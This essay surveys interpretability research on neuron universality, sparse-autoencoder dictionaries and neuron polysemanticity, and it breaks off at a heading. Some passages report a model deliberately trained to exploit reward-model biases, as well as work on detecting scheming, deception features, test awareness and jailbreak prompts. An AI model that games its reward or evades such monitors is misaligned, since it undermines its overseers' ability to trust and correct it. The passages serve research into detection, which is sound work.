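"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" looked for matching neurons in five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through each version and measured how closely the activations of every pair of neurons rose and fell together. To allow for chance, they subtracted the match they found with random mixtures of neurons. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, passed the threshold, which the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. About 4% passed in the small model. The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning, such as medical text.

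Neurons may be the wrong parts to compare across networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features in small language models match across training runs only after a rotation. Similarly, two maps of the same town, one with north at the top and the other with north-east at the top, give different coordinates for the buildings until one map is turned. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites two studies that found very similar SAE features in models of different sizes and designs. But SAEs also find readable features in random networks, so some of this similarity may come from the text rather than from anything the models learned.

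For circuits in language models, it matters more whether attention heads match between separately trained copies of a model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained between 5 and 50 copies of each of 26 small model designs. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern, and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning identical. In one 8-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Taking the best match inflates all these scores. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads also tended to matter more to the model, so a circuit diagram made for one copy may be hard to reuse for another. The heads became considerably more stable when the researchers used a common training technique that keeps weights from growing too large. The vectors that pass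 from layer to layer varied much less between copies than the heads did.

A similar dispute concerns algorithms. Researchers trained small networks to add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, and found that some seemed to use a method they called Clock and others a method they called Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that such networks share the same geometry. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) points out that seemingly contradictory studies often differ in what they count as equivalent. Bird and bat wings, for example, are equivalent in that both are used to fly, but not in structure, since a bird flies on feathers and a bat on skin stretched between its fingers.

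The most ambitious version of universality is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. To test this, researchers put the same items through two models and compare how each arranges them in its representation space. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Wider models score higher by chance, and deeper models have more layers to compare, so their best match is also more likely to be high by chance. After correcting for this, the paper found little evidence that the overall arrangements converge, but models still agreed on which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the models did not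 show the same agreement on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction could have removed the signs of overall convergence, so the question is still open.

Separately trained models therefore seem more alike in the information they hold than in their individual parts. Finding a circuit in one model is a reason to look for a similar one in another, but it may not be there.

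### The same comparison, opposite advice

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue against giving up on understanding neural networks, because cells, genes and brains once looked hopelessly complicated too. They think motifs like the ones Alon described recur because organisms have limited energy and space and are all made of the same kinds of molecules. Networks also have constraints, such as a limited number of weights. They believe people could fully reverse-engineer networks with an effort comparable to the one biology required.

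The history of biology shows that a science can succeed after a confusing start, but it is a biased sample because people remember the sciences that succeeded. Phrenology, which read character from bumps on the skull, failed even though its practitioners also thought they were at the start of a new science.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reach the opposite conclusion in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In a complex system, vast numbers of parts interact, and the behaviour of the whole may not be visible in any of them. They say that meteorologists don't track every molecule of air and that biologists begin with higher-level characteristics. They also doubt that a model of several terabytes can be reduced to an explanation a person could grasp. A short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They consider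 interpretability's record poor, citing saliency maps, the BERT illusion, and SAEs, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They prefer to study and control patterns of activity across many neurons.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no short explanation could cover everything a large model does, but a short explanation might still cover one behaviour. Some biological traits have simple causes and others don't. Sickle-cell disease comes from a small change in one protein, while height depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Nobody could have worked out which of the two had the simple cause just from knowing that the human body is complex. Comparing a model to an organism therefore can't show whether a particular behaviour, such as lying, has a simple cause inside the model.

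### Parts that may have no purpose

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who divided animals into traits and then thought up a use for each one. They compared this to misunderstanding the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces where the arches under a dome meet. The spaces are a by-product of resting a dome on round arches, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect put the spaces there to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought that some traits of animals were by-products too, and that biologists who always expected a purpose would replace each failed story about a trait's use with another.

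Networks can have by-products of this kind. Suppose a network represents "French text" along neuron A's axis and "recipe" along a slanted direction that goes 0.6 along A for every 0.8 along B. A recipe written in English that has a value of 5 along the slanted direction gives A an activation of 0.6 × 5 = 3. This activation comes only from the overlap between the two directions, though someone who notices it might plausibly suggest that the network associates cooking with France.

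In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra described a related danger. She thinks that researchers who look only at finished networks risk accepting explanations that fit what they see but are wrong. Europeans once believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a good Christian honoured to feed a guest, but an evolutionary account shows that the cuckoo is exploiting the bird. In a network, a part may be left over from early training, as the human tailbone is left over from a tail, or it may be a side effect that never had a use. Switching the part off doesn't always show whether it has a use, because the network may behave oddly in a state it never encountered in training.

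Saphra recommends repeating an analysis on copies of the network saved at several points during training. In her own work, text classifiers had fallen into groups that handled new examples differently. She and her co-authors worried that one group might be an earlier stage of the other. The saved copies showed that some networks did move to the better group, but others became more firmly fixed in their own. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that she prefers evolutionary biology to neuroscience as a model for the field. She adapts a line by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training.

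That is too strong as a general rule, because what a network computes depends on its present weights, however it came to have them. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution. Saphra herself accepts that some organs, such as eyes and hearts, have an obvious purpose. Training history is likely to help most when several explanations fit the finished network equally well.

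### Organisms made for the laboratory

Biologists use fruit flies and mice as model organisms because they are convenient to study and have much in common with other animals. AI safety researchers use the term for networks they have deliberately given a particular property, often a flaw. Lindsey and colleagues examined one that Samuel Marks and colleagues had made. Its training data described supposed biases in reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit some of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not others, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem.

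Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversational format, it was active in only one. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would begin a verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. The features had less effect on whether the model recommended chocolate, which depended mostly on ordinary recipe features. They suggest that training had made recommending chocolate in recipes a fixed habit. They could offer this explanation because they knew which biases the model had been trained to exhibit, which supports Saphra's case for looking at training history.

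Researchers can test whether their tools find a flaw by planting one in a network, which they then call a model organism. The term comes from biology, where findings in mice often apply to humans because the two species share an ancestor and much of their biology. A network with a planted flaw may not resemble a naturally flawed one in the same way, and it may store the flaw differently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts model organisms where they suit the question but is most interested in ordinary language models.

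The team uses "model biology" for the study of what drives a model's behaviour. If a model puts a security hole in important code, for example, the team would want to know whether it was scheming or confused. Some of the methods don't involve activations. Researchers can rerun a model's written reasoning many times from a chosen sentence and see how often the answer changes, which is closer to studying an animal's behaviour than its anatomy. The team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but not complete or precise ones, so it hopes to gather enough evidence to explain particular incidents, not to prove that a model is safe. Investigating one incident well could show that a model had schemed, but innocent explanations for a hundred others would not show that it never does.

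## Is there a dictionary of features waiting to be found?

Unlike biologists, who can usually point to the organ they are discussing, researchers who wanted to study the parts of a language model first had to decide what the parts were. Since 2023, the most popular answer has come from a method called dictionary learning. "Dictionary" here is a technical term that predates language models.

In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang described a way to break a signal, such as a sound, into simple waveforms. They called the waveforms atoms and a large collection of them a dictionary. Suppose a recording contains a steady hum and a click. A list of pure tones describes the hum with one entry but needs hundreds for the click, and a list of brief spikes does the opposite. Combining the lists makes it possible to describe the recording with two entries. The combined list is overcomplete, meaning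 it has more entries than it needs, so there are many ways to write the same recording and the method has to look for a short one. Mallat and Zhang's method picks the atom that best matches the signal, subtracts it, and repeats with what is left. They compared a small set of atoms to a small vocabulary, which forces a writer to use a whole phrase where a richer language has a word. They saw near-synonyms as an advantage, and their method did not require the atoms to be the true components of the sound.

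Mallat and Zhang chose their atoms in advance. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who studied vision, had a program learn them from small patches of nature photographs. The program looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild each patch using only a few at a time, an approach known as sparse coding. It learned short edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that cells in Hubel and Wiesel's cats responded to. The program had no data about those cells, so the match was some evidence that the patterns were more than a convenient way to store photographs. Interpretability researchers hoped for something similar from neural networks.

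### Three features in a space for two

The case for an overcomplete dictionary of a network's features rests on the superposition hypothesis. Nelson Elhage and colleagues explored it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with networks that squeeze a list of feature strengths into fewer neurons and then try to recover the list. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sets out the arithmetic of such a network. It multiplies and adds to compress the list, uses the same weights to read each feature back, and sets any negative result to zero. (It also adds a constant, which we can ignore.)

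Two neurons can store three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. As vectors of length 1, these directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). To read each feature back, the network multiplies these activations by the matching numbers in the feature's direction and adds the results, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, the features' original strengths.

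| Active features | Readouts | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The trick fails when features are active together. Two strong features are recovered at half strength, a weak one is lost if a strong one is active too, and all three together cancel out. Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three is active a tenth of the time, independently of the others, more than one is active on about 10% of the occasions when any are. If each is active a hundredth of the time, that falls to about 1%.

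Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that its tidy geometry would. Researchers still dispute how good the evidence is for superposition in real models.

One could try to avoid the problem by training networks that have no superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they tried this and still got polysemantic neurons. To explain why, they consider a neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only in the first situation, the network can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time, and otherwise three words are equally likely. If the neuron is on in the first two situations, two words are always equally likely. The usual training loss, where lower is better, is about 0.8 in the first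 case and 0.7 in the second. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no features overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues decided instead to take an ordinary network and separate its features afterwards, using a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Call the vector of activations x. The SAE rebuilds it as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, or entry, in the dictionary. Each f is how strongly that entry is active, and b is a constant vector that the SAE always adds. The SAE computes each f from the activations just as a neuron computes its output, so the SAE is itself a small network with one neuron per entry.

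A training program adjusts the weights, directions and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over billions of activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the active entries, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer entries at a time but rebuild the activations less accurately. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that otherwise the SAE could lower the second term just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

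The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of entries. Suppose the correct strength of an entry is 1 and λ is 0.2. A value of 1 gives a loss of 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, but a value of 0.9 gives a lower loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries. In either case, training rewards only accuracy and sparsity, and researchers hope that the result will also make sense to people.

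Signal processing has stronger methods for finding a sparse description than the sparse autoencoder Bricken and colleagues used. They chose a weaker method partly because a strong one might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

### From a set of directions to a list of meanings

In the technical sense, any set of directions is a dictionary, including a random one. Most people, though, picture a dictionary as a complete list of a language's words and their meanings, even though real ones leave words out, disagree with each other and give dozens of meanings for "set". Bricken and colleagues' title adds the idea of one meaning per entry, since linguists call a word monosemantic if it has a single meaning.

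Their early results fitted this picture well. They studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry. They found only one neuron with any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. When the dictionary entry activated strongly, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it activated weakly, only a quarter were. Bricken and colleagues also say they picked examples that were easy to analyse.

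Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the same idea in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), first released in 2023. Templeton and colleagues then moved from a toy model to a commercial one, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the team fixed that entry at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

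Such results don't establish that the features were there all along, in a definite number, though they are easily read that way. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a short public version of the 2023 paper, describes "machinery that lets us find these units". The full paper conjectures that there is an ideal set of "true features", which the method would return if the dictionary were large enough. It also includes reservations that spread less widely than this conjecture: it leaves open whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description, and suggests that there may be no correct number of them.

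The most ambitious use of the everyday sense is enumerative safety, a hope that Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to use the list to certify that the model will never do a particular thing, such as lie. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that this hope seems to assume that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it.

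Interpreting the entries is a bigger obstacle than the number of them. About 65% of the entries in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million. At a minute each, one person would need about a hundred working years to check them, but other AI models could share the work. It is less clear what the checker should do with an entry for deception. Templeton and colleagues did find entries related to lying, and they warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them. Any model trained on novels probably needs such an entry. The check would have to establish when the model uses it and rule out harmful behaviour that comes from a combination of entries that are harmless on their own.

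In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) state three testable conditions that a dictionary would have to meet to be canonical. It would have to be complete, with no features missing; atomic, with no entry that breaks down into simpler ones; and unique, with no equally good alternative.

### Do larger dictionaries fill the gaps?

Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of around a billion entries, not counting those that never activate. The missing boroughs may still be represented as combinations of other entries, just as "in New York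 state" and "large city that isn't a capital" together pick out New York City.

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE dictionaries are complete by moving entries between dictionaries of different sizes. They had trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, the smallest with 768 entries and the next with 1,536. For each entry in the larger of these two, they looked for an entry in the smaller one that pointed in nearly the same direction. They found no match for 657 of the 1,536, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Adding these unmatched entries to the smaller SAE generally made its reconstructions more accurate, so they carried information it lacked. Adding the others usually made the reconstructions worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

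These gaps are compatible with a fixed list of true features, since a small dictionary might hold the most common ones and larger dictionaries might add the rest. But if larger dictionaries only added features, the old entries should not change.

### Entries that split, swallow and merge

Dictionaries of different sizes often don't contain the same features. Bricken and colleagues found one entry for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 entries. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384, and they call this feature splitting. Among the dictionaries made for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

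Bricken and colleagues think that true features come in tight clusters, so a small dictionary merges each cluster into one entry and a larger one separates its members. On this view, splitting is like seeing more detail at greater magnification. It should then stop at some dictionary size, but nobody has shown that it does. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred entries that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. They give a reason why the model might need some of these entries, though they sound absurd as a list of concepts. "The" in a physics text makes physics nouns likely, and a model with a separate feature for this combination can predict them more sharply than one that adds a general effect of "the" to a general effect of physics.

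The penalty in the loss could also produce some of these combinations alone. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe any coloured shape using two at a time, while nine entries, one for each combination, can describe it using only one. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have strength 1, using the two separate entries adds λ × 2 to the loss. A single "blue square" entry points halfway between them and needs a strength of 1.41 to reach the same spot, so it adds only λ × 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the SAE's loss is lower with the combined entry, even if colour and shape are unrelated in the network.

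In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem they called absorption. Suppose an SAE has one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both ought to be active on "lion", but the SAE can reduce the penalty by tilting the "lion" direction to include starting with L and leaving the general entry off. The general entry then responds to "lamp" and "ladder" but not to "lion", and its top examples would not reveal the gap. An entry for deception might similarly fail to activate on some common kind of deception that has its own entry, which is a serious worry for anyone who wants to use it as an alarm.

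To test whether entries are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It described each of the original 49,152 directions using about four of its own 2,304 entries. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Rugby broke down partly into sport, Ireland, and words starting with R. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

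This is good evidence that many entries have internal structure, but weaker evidence that they are nothing but combinations. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Science, fame and German apply to Max Planck as much as to Einstein, and whatever distinguishes the two may be in the other 45%.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

SAE training starts from random numbers. If there is a definite list of features to find, changing those numbers should matter little. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the starting numbers. They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity passed a fixed threshold. In Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model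 from Meta, dictionaries of about 131,000 shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

The unshared entries were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One dictionary had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest available match in the other dictionary responded to odd characters inside longer words.

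Overlap rose with longer training, so some of the disagreement may come from unfinished training. SAEs with the penalty described above agreed more than the newer kind that keeps a fixed number of entries, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which is the opposite of what the conjecture about true features predicts.

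Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each dictionary entry reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but most entries reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Their dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and their test for a match was looser, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

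Removing the stable entries damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable entries are active less often. Descriptions of unstable entries also tended to be about fragments of spelling, while those of stable entries were more often about phrases or grammatical roles.

Together, the unstable entries covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Two maps can likewise cover the same town with their grids at different angles. If this is right, part of the dictionary is reproducible and the rest describes a real region that has no preferred set of entries. A safety check would not need unique entries as long as every dictionary covered the same region, but it would need to examine that region as a whole,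 and a list of separate entries is a poor way to do that.

Some concepts seem to be like this by nature. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, with Sunday next to Monday. By intervening on two models, they showed that the models use the circle to work out, for example, which day is two days after Monday. A circle has two dimensions, so no single direction can capture it. An SAE can reconstruct the activations well with one entry per day or with some other set of entries, but the list of entries doesn't show that they form a cycle. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that different SAEs should be expected to learn different entries for concepts like this, since several sets describe them equally well.

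### What the rebuilt model can no longer do

A dictionary could capture what a model does without being canonical. Researchers test how much it captures by replacing the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the model continue from there. Bricken and colleagues did this with a one-layer model and scored their dictionaries on a scale where 0% means the reconstruction is as bad as deleting the neurons' output and 100% means nothing is lost. Their main dictionary scored 79% and their largest 94.5%.

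Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because they use deleting a whole layer as the baseline, and that damages a model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a less encouraging measurement by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. With a dictionary of 16 million entries inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Whatever GPT-4 had gained from the other 90% was in the part of the activations that the dictionary left out. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that a dictionary that kept growing would eventually have an entry for every example and explain nothing.

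The lost part might not matter for a particular job, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using an SAE to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions. Some of these prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to comply when it would normally refuse. The team also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They compared the SAE with a linear probe, which learns one direction from labelled examples. They expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful dictionary entries should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training examples.

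The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used the best single SAE entry couldn't fit its training examples. A detector with about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues note that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE should not list one. But that would not easily explain why a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on new prompts than a probe trained on the real activations. Both probes had the same labels, so the SAE must have lost useful information. The team gave SAE research a lower priority and said it was unclear whether "true concepts" exist at all. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later described the team's broader move away from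 ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems on which it could measure progress.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar verdict on a range of classification tasks. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe a pattern in which SAEs seemed to help at first, but the advantage disappeared once the team had worked hard on a simple alternative. Some earlier studies had succeeded with SAEs, for example in removing a bias from a classifier, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that each studied a single example and that some used weaker comparisons than others.

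### Finding what nobody was looking for

These comparisons all began with a concept that was already named and labelled. Linear probes have an advantage there, but they can't be used for a concept nobody has thought of. In 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued on these grounds that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. A discovery tool only has to find something true that people would otherwise have missed, so its list of features doesn't need to be complete or unique.

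Of the three base64 entries in the medium-sized dictionary, one preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third made no sense until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for that in advance. Smith and colleagues also got some use from their SAE, which revealed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. A probe could have learned to detect this difference instead of harmfulness, so they fixed the data before running the comparison.

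The case for SAEs as discovery tools is weaker than it may seem, though. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the formatting problem without an SAE, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found such problems with simpler methods. An entry that looks meaningful also still needs testing, because SAEs produce readable entries even for networks with random weights. Bricken and colleagues tested theirs by removing entries or forcing them on and checking the effect on the model's predictions, which the SAE's training doesn't use.

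By 2026, people who worked with SAEs mostly treated them this way, as a source of leads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, see which entries were active, and look among them for one that reflects a more general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then monitor other conversations for that entry or include it in an attribution graph. The procedure starts from a known incident and needs only a few entries to be right, whereas enumerative safety would need all of them to be.

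In practice, an SAE produces too many leads because it describes one token at a time. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of active entries, and a long one millions. Many concern grammar or word choice. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model had to give the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active entries were about digits and arithmetic, but the most active entry of the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

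Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of dictionary on many conversations. It preferred the averaged entries as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. But when it used the entries to pick the right turn out of ten, it was right 95% of the time with the ordinary ones and 74% with the averaged ones, because the ordinary ones often included specific words from the text. Which dictionary is better depends on whether the researcher wants to know what a passage says or what kind of passage it is.

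## Was the move away from neurons forced by evidence?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders largely because they believe a model's own neurons are too muddled to read. On this view, a network packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron, and researchers must unpack them before studying anything. "Packed", "folded" and "tangled" are metaphors too, and they make it seem necessary to train a second network to do the untangling. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the view rests on misread evidence, some of which he had helped to publish. Other researchers were going back to neurons at about the same time.

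### A neuron for cats and cars

The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argued that it does not detect something cats and cars have in common, because images generated to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They hoped for a way to "unfold" a network, turning a neuron like this into several pure features.

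Olah and colleagues blamed superposition for neurons that respond to unrelated things. Their evidence was a circuit in which a car neuron, which detects windows above wheels, passes its signal to several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. Since the network already had a pure car neuron, they thought the mixing was no accident and probably let the network use fewer neurons. This would work as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, because a later layer could separate them again.

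One neuron and one circuit are a small basis for a theory, and the evidence for both was incomplete. The claim about 4e:55 rested on feature visualisation, which doesn't always show how a neuron responds to photographs. The circuit showed the car signal entering the dog neurons but not a later neuron recovering it.

Some retellings were more confident than Olah and colleagues had been. In *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the writer considers whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars might detect sleekness, in which case snakes and ferrets should activate it too. The writer then says that experiments have ruled this out and that these neurons respond only to cats and cars.

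### What the low scores of 2023 measured

In 2023 Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to describe every neuron in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to guess the neuron's activations on other passages, and the researchers checked how well the guesses matched the real activations. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

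In the same year, Bricken and colleagues graded the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains that this score meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

Low scores like these may arise because the neurons have no simple meaning, or because GPT-4 wrote poor descriptions or made poor guesses from good ones. Someone who already thinks of networks as tangled will probably take the scores as confirmation. In a comment on the same post about superposition, a reader suggested another explanation, that models might use concepts people don't recognise, just as someone who has never studied thermodynamics might not see that a direction tracks entropy.

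The scores were a good reason to try something other than neurons, as were the BERT illusion and the other studies that found neurons responding to unrelated things. But none of this showed that neurons would remain unreadable with better tools, and few people seem to have kept checking.

### Cats, cars and the letter V

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his new account of 4e:55, that the neuron detects a V shape cats and cars share. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, adds that pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also push the neuron's sum up, while round faces, balls and wheels push it down.

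The older picture-building program may have caused the mistake. InceptionV1 was trained on so many photographs of cats and dogs that the program could add whiskers and fur to an image whether or not the neuron detected animals. Cammarata's team made the program produce images that activate the network more like real photographs do. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation, which researchers had usually ignored.

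The fireboat is good evidence, since nobody would have expected it from a neuron for cats and cars. But "V shape" is a loose description, and it has to cover the cat legs too. A stricter test would be to draw plain Vs at different angles and widths and measure the neuron's response, as Olah and colleagues did with curves.

Cammarata also rejects the account of the car circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. Suppose a dog raises two neurons, P and Q, by 2 each, while a car raises only P, by 1. A later neuron with a weight of 1 on P and −1 on Q would get 2 − 2 = 0 from a dog and 1 from a car. If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should combine them in a similar way. Cammarata says that none does. He never saw another circuit of this kind and doesn't know of anyone who has published one.

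According to Leiphone, his team traced signals through the circuit, removed parts of it, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Dogs dominated the pictures because they dominated the training data. The car's signal passes from these detectors to neurons for cars as well as neurons for dogs.

The absence of a neuron that separates cars from dogs is stronger evidence than a new label for what the pictures share. With enough ingenuity, one can find something that almost any set of pictures has in common, but such a neuron either exists or doesn't. The evidence that it doesn't exist still depends on how thoroughly the team looked.

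### Was the network at fault?

Cammarata acknowledges that when he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1's last layer, they found almost no neurons they could interpret. He attributes this partly to weak tools and partly to the network's 2014 design. When he retrained the network with later design changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, he found that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

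He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have separate neurons for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, the small versions should instead have had many neurons that each responded to several unrelated concepts.

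For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can output positive or negative numbers, so he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

This 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 come from different models and measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared. A neuron can have one main job even if no short description captures half of its variation. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one treats as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He kept the number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

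### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

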